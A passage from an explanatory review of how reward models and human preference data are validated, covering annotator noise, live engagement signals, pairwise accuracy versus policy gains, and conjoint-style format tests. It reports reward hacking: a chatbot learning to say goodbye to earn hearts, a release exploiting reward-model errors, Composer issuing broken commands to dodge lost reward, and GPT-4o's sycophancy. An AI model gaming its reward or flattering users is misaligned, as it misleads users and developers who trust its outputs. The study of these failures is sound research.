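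| Who gave the answers | How often one person repeats their answer, in the same order | Share choosing A when it appears second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time | 52% | 60% |
| 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B | 100% | 60% |
| 20% always pick A and the rest toss a coin | 60% | 60% |
| Nobody has a preference, but people pick the first response 60% of the time | 52% | 40% |

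The 0.41 describes a typical annotator only if everyone slightly prefers A. If each annotator always picks the same response but annotators differ from each other, it makes a strong disagreement look like a weak preference. If annotators favour whichever response comes first, it reflects the order in which the responses appear. A single round of labels isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but researchers can do so by repeating the questions and swapping the order of the responses.

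Randomising the order of responses cancels a bias towards the first one, but it doesn't cancel the effects of instructions that every annotator reads or working conditions that many share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or fatigue could shift annotators' judgements. Such effects average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but not if they persistently push one way. Suppose rested annotators prefer a detailed answer 60% of the time and tired ones only 30%. If tired annotators supply 70% of the labels, the detailed answer wins 39% of the time, and collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes that figure more precise. The paper presents the shift as a hypothesis to test and has no data on whether it happens.

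### Dropping ties and weak preferences

Developers often remove uncertain labels, which also makes annotators look more consistent. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, cites earlier work in which people agreed on about 63% of comparisons when ties counted as an answer and 81% when the researchers left ties out. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, two annotators gave the same answer only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners in only 10% of cases. In the rest, one saw a winner and the other saw a tie. Most of their disagreement was about whether there was a difference worth reporting, which a test without ties doesn't measure.

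The filtering in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* went further. After quality checks, the researchers had 821 judgements. They dropped 148 ties and then 382 slight preferences, citing the low retest agreement, and so trained and tested the reward model on the remaining 291. They also reported its accuracy on the comparisons where it was most confident:

| Comparisons tested | Share of the 821 judgements | Accuracy |
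|---|---|---|
| All 291 strong preferences | 35% | 72.8% |
| Most confident three quarters | 27% | 76.2% |
| Most confident half | 18% | 83.7% |
| Most confident quarter | 9% | 88.8% |

These figures are correct, but the 72.8% leaves out slight preferences, so it isn't the model's accuracy on all the preferences people expressed. If the model predicted 55% of the slight preferences, for instance, its accuracy on all 673 judgements with a winner would be about 63%. It might do better, because slight preferences can still be informative. Agreement of 58.6% is consistent with people picking their usual favourite about 70% of the time, but with only 29 comparisons, they could also have been choosing at random.

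Filtering by the model's confidence is easier to justify than filtering by the strength of people's preferences. A developer can use the reward model only when its scores for the two responses are far apart and ask a person about the rest, so the higher accuracy applies to the cases where the model is used. The developer can't select cases by strength of preference in this way, because they learn it only after the person has answered.

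## Do reward models predict what users choose in real use?

Someone who makes the same choice twice on a labelling page may still behave differently when they need an answer for work. What people do with responses in a product they use for their own purposes is the closest equivalent to a purchase. Companies record a lot of this behaviour, but much of it, such as tapping a heart under a response, takes little effort or commitment. Keeping code that an AI system wrote is closer to a purchase, because the user then has to maintain it.

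### What each kind of behaviour leaves out

| Behaviour | What the data miss | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting for one of two responses | Users who skip the vote | The layout, or a wish to try the feature |
| Reacting with a heart or thumb | Nearly all responses | The end of a pleasant conversation |
| Accepting a suggestion | Moments when the system suggested nothing | A system that suggests only when acceptance is likely |
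| Asking again or complaining | Users who give up silently | A new need, or a correct refusal |
| Returning the next day | What the user got from the visit | Habit, a deadline or a lack of alternatives |

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that a new version of its autocomplete made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept 38.4% of them, which is again about 30. The whole gain could therefore come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which is useful but doesn't improve the remaining suggestions.

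Follow-up messages are also hard to interpret. *WildReward* (2026) analysed a sample of 10,000 and found that about 82% expressed no explicit feedback and 17% were negative. Some users complained when the AI system had correctly refused a request, so a reward model trained on complaints could learn to favour complying with requests that should be refused. Fewer repeated questions can mean that users were satisfied or that they gave up. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) interprets a drop in repeated questions during a live test on the RedNote platform as satisfaction, and the rise in other engagement measures supports this interpretation.

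### Predicting hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a response with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so they raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. In a test on 5,000 later conversations, the model would score a random response with a heart above a random one without 85% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with accuracy at choosing between two responses to the same prompt, because the paired responses come from different conversations. Users often give a heart as they say goodbye, so the model could do well by recognising conversations that are ending.

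The researchers then compared the model's scores with past A/B tests, which are live experiments that assign users to versions at random. Ten versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often live users gave heart reactions. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be from about 0.80 to 0.99. The correlation is also between averages, so it doesn't show that the model could predict an individual user's reaction.

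None of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. For a harder test, Han and colleagues trained three new versions with different weights on the heart model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and ran a live experiment with at least a million prompts per version:

| Weight on hearts | Rise in predicted score | Rise in real hearts (95% range) | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
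|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 9.7% (1 to 19%) | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 28% (19 to 37%) | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The heart model put the versions in the right order, and the predicted rises are within the margin of error of the real ones. (The ranges treat every prompt as independent. Many users sent several, so the true ranges are probably wider.)

Training on hearts had side effects. Both heart-trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, probably because they came at the end of pleasant conversations, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. Han and colleagues also found that the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from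 false ones. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so the drop in that score suggests that annotators and users rewarded different things.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The odds were 8% higher for each 10-point increase in the percentage of hearts. But people who already like a product may both give hearts and return. A 28% rise takes hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages, an increase of 0.028 percentage points. If the percentage refers to messages, that would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%, even if the effect were causal.

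### From annotators' choices to live engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a product in which users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chat with AI characters. Annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on these rankings provided the main training signal. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the product and 19.4% in how much active users used it.

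This is good evidence that annotators' choices can guide a product towards higher engagement, but not that the reward model alone raised engagement, since some releases added other improvements, such as image generation. The company also used the reward model to help decide which versions to release, so the results don't show how users would have responded to the versions it scored poorly.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, a higher rate than for any successful version, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. On prompts from internal testers, the rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now treat any rate above 65% as a warning, though that threshold rests mainly on this one failure.

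On later batches of annotations, their reward models predicted only 55 to 60% of individual choices correctly for recorded conversations, and 50 to 55% for live chats with annotators. A reward model can predict single choices badly and still rank two versions correctly, because averaging over thousands of prompts cancels many of the errors, unless they all favor the same version.

Another Meta team found errors of that kind. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They fixed their method before a series of A/B tests and then checked 113 comparisons between versions, of which 68 had a clear effect on engagement:

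| Models compared | Clear live effects | Classifier alone: right / wrong direction | Combined score: right / wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability tier | 33 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 |
| Different tiers | 35 | 1 / 31 | 33 / 0 |

In the remaining cases the method made no clear prediction. The classifier was useful for small changes but got almost all large ones wrong. It was trained on logs of earlier assistants, and a model from another tier may differ in ways those logs didn't cover. The combined score adds three other features, including whether the new model is from a higher or lower tier. The classifier's predictions were also reversed in an earlier batch of tests, where the tier feature corrected them. This means the correction came mostly from knowing the model's tier rather than from judging its responses better. Within a tier, the combined score's improvement was too small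 to distinguish from chance.

### When users ask more of a better model

A reward model can also disagree with a live experiment without being wrong. Offline tests give every version the same prompts, but users change what they ask after seeing what a model can do. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both write a usable routine email 90% of the time. For difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to try something harder. If 100 people use each model, 90 make a second request:

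| Model | Routine second requests | Difficult second requests | Usable drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 10 | 83% |
| New | 10 | 80 | 72% |

A live experiment that counts copied drafts would favour the old model, although the new one is at least as good at both tasks. The new model would have scored 88% on the old model's requests, but it received harder requests, which lowered its score by 16 points to 72%.

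Li proves that the two kinds of test must agree if the gap on identical prompts is large enough relative to how much the prompts change and how unevenly the new model performs across them. Companies can roughly check this condition before an experiment. They can also report success separately for easy and hard requests, which would reveal the problem in the email example. Otherwise, a model could raise its success rate just by steering people towards easy tasks.

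### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The model had become sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the tests before release had looked favourable:

| Signal | Result before release | Why it misled, or didn't |
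|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, newly added as a training reward | The change looked beneficial on its own | User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy |
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | None of those that guided the release tracked sycophancy |
| A/B tests | Users seemed to like the model | They had no measure that separated usefulness from flattery |
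| Expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off | They were right, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response |

OpenAI's A/B tests generally cover thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Citing four employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in the test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and said several changes may have combined, so the thumbs data may not have been the only cause.

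The offline and live results agreed. A reward model that perfectly predicted thumbs ratings, votes and daily return visits would also have scored the update well. OpenAI's mistake was to treat those signals as sufficient evidence that the model was good for users. The live test may also have predicted the public reaction poorly, since ChatGPT's most vocal users complained at once. But vocal users aren't a random sample, and OpenAI withdrew the update too soon to learn whether people would have stopped coming back.

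An A/B test against the previous version can also miss gradual drift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the version that the company restored was also too sycophantic.

### Kept code and completed tasks

In programming, researchers can compare what people prefer with whether the code works. *SWE-IF* (2025) found that, across 31 language models, combining whether the code worked with how well it followed instructions predicted human preference substantially better than either measure alone. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected more than 11,604 votes from programmers using a coding assistant, and its ranking of ten models differed from rankings based on chat votes or fixed benchmarks. This difference could be due more to the tasks than to the people.

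Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, directly on how users respond. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report an A/B test in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in which the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the improvement in satisfaction.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the data. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it asked more clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. In both cases the recorded behaviour looked better because the data left out failures.

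### Is behaviour the right standard?

Supporters of behavioural data can argue that users know what they need and have to use the results, while annotators judge answers to other people's questions by guidelines they didn't write. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually found a use for it. An OpenAI spokesperson similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful.

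Asking people to reflect can also produce misleading answers. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting help, but it had almost no relationship with their choices. The effort a task required had a correlation of about 0.60 with those choices. The average rankings of urgency and effort were close, at 2.06 and 2.18, so people hadn't dismissed effort. But they were clearly wrong about urgency, and a developer who relied on their rankings would have prioritized the wrong factor.

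Critics reply that people can return to something that serves them badly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic systems left people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these systems as more trustworthy and mentioned their objectivity about as often as people who had used a less flattering system, so some may have mistaken flattery for an honest assessment rather than knowingly chosen it.

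The attraction may last for some people. Fortune (2026) reported protests against OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o, which 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used every day. These users stayed with GPT-4o after newer models arrived, so they are the ones most likely to be attached to it.

However, knowing a tool's drawbacks doesn't always change whether people choose it. Participants in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) recognised that they understood their code less well with a coding agent than with a chatbot, but they still preferred the agent. Most wanted to be able to switch between the two. Preferring the agent may make sense for someone who needs a working script, but not for someone learning to program.

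A longer experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to an agreeable or a candid version of an assistant for several weeks and record how often they return. They would then show each volunteer both versions' answers to that person's earlier questions, explain the difference in neutral words, and let them choose which version to use for the next month. Because volunteers would have to use the version they chose, the choice would show how they act as well as what they prefer on reflection. The researchers would also measure results that don't depend on approval, such as whether code passed its tests or whether a quarrel ended.

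If most people who had often returned to the agreeable version chose it again, that would cast doubt on the claim that they wouldn't endorse their own behaviour. If most switched and were still content a month later, return rates would be a poor target for a reward model. The result would be hardest to act on if people knowingly kept a version that left them worse off. The experiment could show that this happens, but not whether a developer should train for what users choose or for what benefits them.

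## Does predicting choices better produce a better language model?

Developers usually need a reward model both to predict which of two responses a person will prefer and to steer a policy towards responses that nobody has compared. They steer the policy in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. In policy training, the developer adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

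### Right on 90% of pairs

Suppose 5% of a policy's responses contain a confident falsehood, and a reward model scores these above all the others but ranks everything else correctly. Two random responses are both free of the flaw about 90% of the time, so the reward model's pairwise accuracy is about 90%. But when the reward model picks the top response from 16 candidates, it picks a flawed one 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), because that is the chance that at least one candidate has the flaw.

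A second reward model ranks the worst 45% of responses at random among themselves but orders every other pair correctly. Both responses in a random pair come from that group 20% of the time, and the model gets half of those pairs wrong, so its accuracy is also 90%.

| Candidates | First model picks a flawed response | Second model misses the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 19% | 3% |
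| 16 | 56% | Under 0.001% |
| 64 | 96% | Practically never |

Policy training raises the share of flawed responses above 5%, which makes the first model's error more damaging. The policy's scores keep rising while the true quality of its responses falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Accuracy would be a much better guide if reward models made only random errors. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse the case where each score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Under those assumptions, the correlation between score and quality determines the pairwise accuracy. It also equals the share of the possible gain that best-of-n sampling achieves, compared with choosing by true quality:

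share of possible gain = sin(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

An accuracy of 75% then gives 71% of the possible gain, and 90% gives 95%, however many candidates there are.

### Ten reward models with reversed labels

To see how well accuracy works in practice, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data, each with a different share of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the "true" reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which made 90 pairings. For each pairing, they compared the improvement from using the substitute with the improvement from using the "true" reward.

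Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method of policy training. The paper calls the relationship weak, which understates those figures, but pairings of substitute and true reward models with similar accuracy often gave quite different results. Stronger selection hardly ever reduced true quality when one model served as the true reward, but it did so for nearly all the substitutes when another model was used.

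The 90 pairings also come from only ten models, which differ mainly in how many random label errors they were trained on. Accuracy ought to work relatively well for models that differ in this way.

Calibration correlated only weakly with the best-of-n results (0.17) and hardly at all with the PPO results (0.06). Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so the kind of scale errors that made the smartwatch forecasts overconfident don't affect it.

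### Human votes on the trained policies

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, people judged the policies that the reward models had helped to train. The paper's benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, has 16,038 response pairs with votes by 6,120 users of LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. It also has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that programs can mark as right or wrong. The researchers calculated 12 measures of reward-model quality from these data.

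They then had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model to prefer the top-scoring response over another one. LM Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and three unaltered models, without knowing which was which.

Pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted the results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Some reward models were good at ranking the 20 language models in the vote data, but this ability had almost no relationship with the results, which makes sense because training requires a reward model to choose among responses from a single language model. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but the researchers had picked reward models that did well on it, so their scores varied little.

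The gains were small. The best reward model produced a policy that would beat the untrained version in about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the untrained version, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

The correlation of 0.77 may also partly arise because the votes used to measure accuracy, the votes on the trained policies, and most of the training prompts all came from the same website, LM Arena. A reward model that had learned which style LM Arena users like would do well on both sets of votes. When the researchers adjusted the final results for style, the correlations with the human-vote measures fell slightly, but those with the correctness measures did not.

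### Accurate but slow to teach

A reward model can also rank responses perfectly and still be a poor teacher, because it gives them nearly the same score. Developers usually train a policy to maximise

average reward − λ × distance from the original policy

The second term stops the policy from changing too much, and λ sets how strongly. The policy that does best by this formula multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. As 1/λ increases from zero, the true quality of its responses initially changes at a rate equal to

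correlation between score and quality × spread of scores × spread of quality

where each spread is a standard deviation over the responses the policy writes. Pairwise accuracy is related to the correlation but says nothing about the spread of the scores.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the square of that spread the reward variance. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3). If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

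Suppose a policy nearly always writes one of two answers. A perfectly accurate reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and its scores differ widely only for answers that the policy almost never writes. A less accurate model scores the two answers 0.9 and 0.1 but ranks some of the rare answers wrongly. The second model's gap is 80 times as large, so for the same λ it shifts the policy's log-odds towards the better answer 80 times as far. Multiplying all of the first model's scores by 80 would produce the same shift on this prompt, but it would also magnify the large gaps elsewhere.

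High accuracy isn't necessary, either. Suppose a reward model ranks the best of 100 possible responses first but reverses the order of the other 99. It ranks only 2% of pairs correctly, yet a policy that maximises its score will write the best response. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a model this inaccurate can improve the policy far faster than training with a perfectly accurate one. They also show that the same reward model's scores can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem of low variance, since it picks the top-scoring response however small its lead.

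### RewardBench 2 and the policies it should predict

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict both uses. For best-of-n sampling, 113 reward models each chose one of 16 responses to every question from seven other benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The researchers used a fairly weak language model to write the responses, because stronger ones got too many of the 16 right for the choice to matter much.

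The researchers trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored 60.0, 64.8, 67.9 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to 59.5, 59.9, 60.4 and 59.8 respectively. Very low RewardBench 2 scores did somewhat predict poor results, partly because the researchers had included reward models trained on reversed labels. Above about 50, a higher score made little difference. The researchers reported the best version saved during each training run, which could hide over-optimisation later in the run.

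Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly when used with PPO. They were built on a different language model from the policy, or trained on prompts unlike those used with PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a successful reward model instead of using the model itself. In a separate test on 977 prompts, they found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built on, or a related one. That bias might contribute to the poor results, but they didn't test this.

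Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker link with policy training. They trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. ArmoRM also decided which responses counted as better when they measured accuracy, including on RewardBench 2. The table shows rank correlations between accuracy and the policy's improvement, calculated from their published results:

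| Policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | −0.24 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama, 1 billion | −0.40 | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | −0.89 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.56 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero, and only the −0.89 does. The other results fit Malik and colleagues' finding that most decent reward models train language models about equally well, so their ranking depends largely on other factors.

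A reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy being trained. The reward model internlm2-1.8b was right on 82.8% of pairs from the training prompts, a higher share than seven of the other twelve. It improved the OLMo policy more than any of the others did. But after it was used to train the smaller Llama policy, a GPT judge preferred that policy's responses to the untrained version's only 0.9% of the time.

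The choice of true reward matters just as much. When Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model as the true reward, the correlation for the smaller Llama policy on training prompts rose from −0.11 to 0.76. Five of the 13 reward models tested came from the same Skywork series, and they took the top five places. Simulations like these can show that accuracy sometimes fails to predict a better language model, but not how often it would fail if people supplied the true reward.

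### Errors that help

The harm-aware measure in the last column comes from Shang and colleagues' theory that some errors are harmless or even useful. In one of their simulations, a policy writes the best response 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and bad ones otherwise. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, for an average of 0. In this simplified setting, training changes the policy's preference for a response at a rate equal to

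probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

| Reward for the mediocre response | Push towards the best response | Push towards the mediocre response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| −1 (wrong) | 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 | 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 |

The policy moves mainly towards the mediocre response and stays there for a long time with the correct rewards, but it moves directly to the best response with the wrong ones.

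When a reward model ranks a worse response above a better one, harm-aware accuracy does not count this as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's current average, because training will usually discourage that response anyway. This clearly improved the correlation for the two Llama policies but barely improved it for the others.

### How many reward models?

*Personalized RewardBench* reports rank correlations between accuracy and response quality of 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO, based on only six reward models. A language model judged the responses against each user's scoring guide. Internlm2-1.8b was again an exception, with the lowest accuracy of the six but the second-best results in both tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90.

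The paper defends its rankings on the grounds that each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the estimate of each reward model's accuracy fairly precise, but the correlation still includes only six reward models. Training with two of them also left the PPO policy worse than before, in a set-up with no penalty for moving away from the original policy.

The last column below gives approximate 95% ranges, treating each reward model as an independent case:

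| Source | Reward models | Use | Correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* | 9 | Policy training | 0.77 | 0.2 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-n | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Shang and colleagues, OLMo policy | 13 | Policy training | −0.89 | −0.97 to −0.65 |
| Shang and colleagues, Qwen policy | 13 | Policy training | 0.18 | −0.4 to 0.7 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Best-of-n | 0.26 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
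| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Policy training | 0.37 | −0.6 to 0.9 |

The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the reward models share a base model or training data. The only precise positive result is for best-of-n sampling on tasks that mostly have right answers. All the policies have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Designing a product nobody has tested

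Firms also use conjoint models to find products that respondents never saw, and the search tends to select designs whose forecasts happen to be too high. If ten designs are equally good and each forecast has an independent error of typically 4 percentage points, the design with the best forecast will look about 6 points better than it is.

A good hit rate doesn't guarantee a good design either, because two models with identical hit rates can recommend different products. In the smartwatch study, adjusting the text survey's scale left every predicted choice unchanged but switched the recommended watch from gold to silver.

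But the firm's search is much safer than policy training. The firm combines familiar features, so the main risk is that people like a combination more or less than they would be expected to from its parts. The firm can also show the winning design to new respondents before building it, whereas policy training can reward unfamiliar text many thousands of times without any new human judgments.

### What a good policy leaves open

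Accuracy comes closest to being enough for best-of-n sampling with a modest number of candidates, if the test pairs resemble those candidates and the errors are close to random. It isn't enough for policy training, because the policy's responses change as it learns, and their scores may be too close together for the policy to learn much from them.

Training a policy slightly toward higher reward improves it only if higher scores go with better responses among those the policy currently writes. This can be true of a reward model that has low accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses, and false of one that has high accuracy. Very low accuracy is still a reason to doubt the reward model.

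A good policy also doesn't show that the reward model recovered people's preferences. Malik and colleagues trained almost equally good policies with reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, so a policy's quality is weak evidence of which reward model trained it. In Shang and colleagues' simulation, the policy even learned faster from the wrong reward than from the correct one. A developer who inferred preferences from the wrong reward's scores would conclude that people dislike the mediocre response as much as the bad ones, when they like it almost as much as the best.

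## Which validation design separates preferences from format?

A reward model can predict held-out choices well, and even train a good policy, without having learned what people want. To check, a developer needs a test that would give different results for a model that learned preferences and a model that learned the question format. The most direct such test changes the question format between training and testing.

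### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose the systematic part of a response's utility in format f is

μ(f) × [V + B(f)]

V is what people value in the response regardless of how they are asked. B(f) is what the format adds, for example because a side-by-side layout makes length more noticeable, and μ(f) is the format's scale. With enough data, a reward model trained on comparisons learns V + B(comparison).

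If the model has recovered preferences, B is small compared with V, and the model should do about as well in another format as in its own. If it has learned the format, B is large, and much of its accuracy should disappear when the format changes. Raw accuracy can't settle the matter, because people may answer less consistently in one format than in the other. The fair comparison is with attainable accuracy, the best that any model could do in that format:

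share of attainable lead = (accuracy − 50%) / (attainable accuracy − 50%)

How far this share should fall depends on the size of B. Assume that differences between responses in V and in B are normally distributed, and that the two formats' effects are equally variable and unrelated to V or to each other. The utility gaps in the two formats then have a correlation of

ρ = variance of V / (variance of V + variance of B)

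and the formats favour the same response in a proportion 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/180° of pairs. The last column below applies to a model that has learned its own format perfectly. The lower figure is for people who answer almost without error, and the higher one for people who answer very noisily.

| Variance of B relative to V | Pairs where both formats favour the same response | Share of attainable lead in the other format |
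|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A quarter | 80% | 59–80% |
| Equal | 67% | 33–50% |
| Four times | 56% | 13–20% |

A change of format can expose only habits that the two formats don't share, so the assumption that the formats' effects are unrelated is important. If people favour long responses in both formats for reasons they wouldn't defend, a model that learned only this habit would keep its whole lead when the format changes.

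### Traits and methods

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method of measuring it. They recommend measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix. The middle column below comes from their made-up illustration, and the last column gives a counterpart for AI responses:

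| What the two measurements share | Correlation | Counterpart for AI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | 0.89 | Helpfulness comparisons, repeated |
| Trait only | 0.57 | Helpfulness, compared and rated |
| Method only | 0.51 | Helpfulness and accuracy, both compared |
| Neither | 0.22 | Helpfulness compared, accuracy rated |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Measurements of one trait by different methods should correlate substantially (0.57 here). That correlation should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods (0.22), and higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method (0.51). The traits should also correlate with each other in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses. The gap between 0.51 and 0.22 indicates how much the shared method adds. Helpful AI responses tend to be accurate,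 which would raise both correlations but wouldn't by itself create a gap between them.

Real tests often failed. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske cite, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13. The association test's low reliability, 0.28, explains only part of this low correlation, which would still have been about 0.48 if the two methods had measured exactly the same thing.

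In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that raw correlations mix real differences with measurement error in this way, and that the original guidelines include no significance tests. They measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, estimate correlations corrected for measurement error, and test the requirements formally. A developer could do the same with several judgements per response.

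The matrix also shows why a second format has to be very different from the first. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum between them. The data set that Wang and colleagues describe has ratings and comparisons of the same pairs of responses, so developers could train a reward model on either format and test it on both. But the same annotators gave the ratings and the comparisons with both responses in view, so agreement between the two formats is closer to reliability than to validity.

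### The same partworths, up to scale

A correlation doesn't reveal which features gained or lost weight when the method changed. For conjoint data, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere introduced a more precise test in 1993. It asks whether two data sources have the same partworths apart from one scale factor. Hensher and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Estimate the partworths separately from each source and add the two log-likelihoods.
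2. Estimate them again from both sources together, forcing one set to be a constant multiple of the other.
3. Double the difference between the two totals, and compare it with a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of shared partworths.

Suppose there are six partworths, and the separate models have log-likelihoods of −1,210 and −1,340, which sum to −2,550. If the combined model reaches −2,553, the test statistic is 6. The 5% threshold with five degrees of freedom is 11.1, so the data are consistent with a difference in scale alone. If the combined model reaches only −2,560, the statistic is 20, and at least one feature matters more in one source than in the other. If only scale differs, plotting one set of partworths against the other should give points near a straight line through the origin. The comparison excludes constants that capture the average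 appeal of an option, because they absorb the effects of whatever each source left out.

By 1999, according to Hensher and colleagues, researchers had run more than a dozen such tests with "few serious rejections". Carson and colleagues describe one in which Swait and Louviere asked people which products they would consider and which they would choose, and found that the preferences differed only in scale. In another, models of where people shop transferred between Edmonton, Eindhoven and Oslo, but not to Orlando. These results are encouraging, but a small study can easily miss a real difference, and the experiments on the value of travel time show that relative weights sometimes change.

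### One multiplier per format

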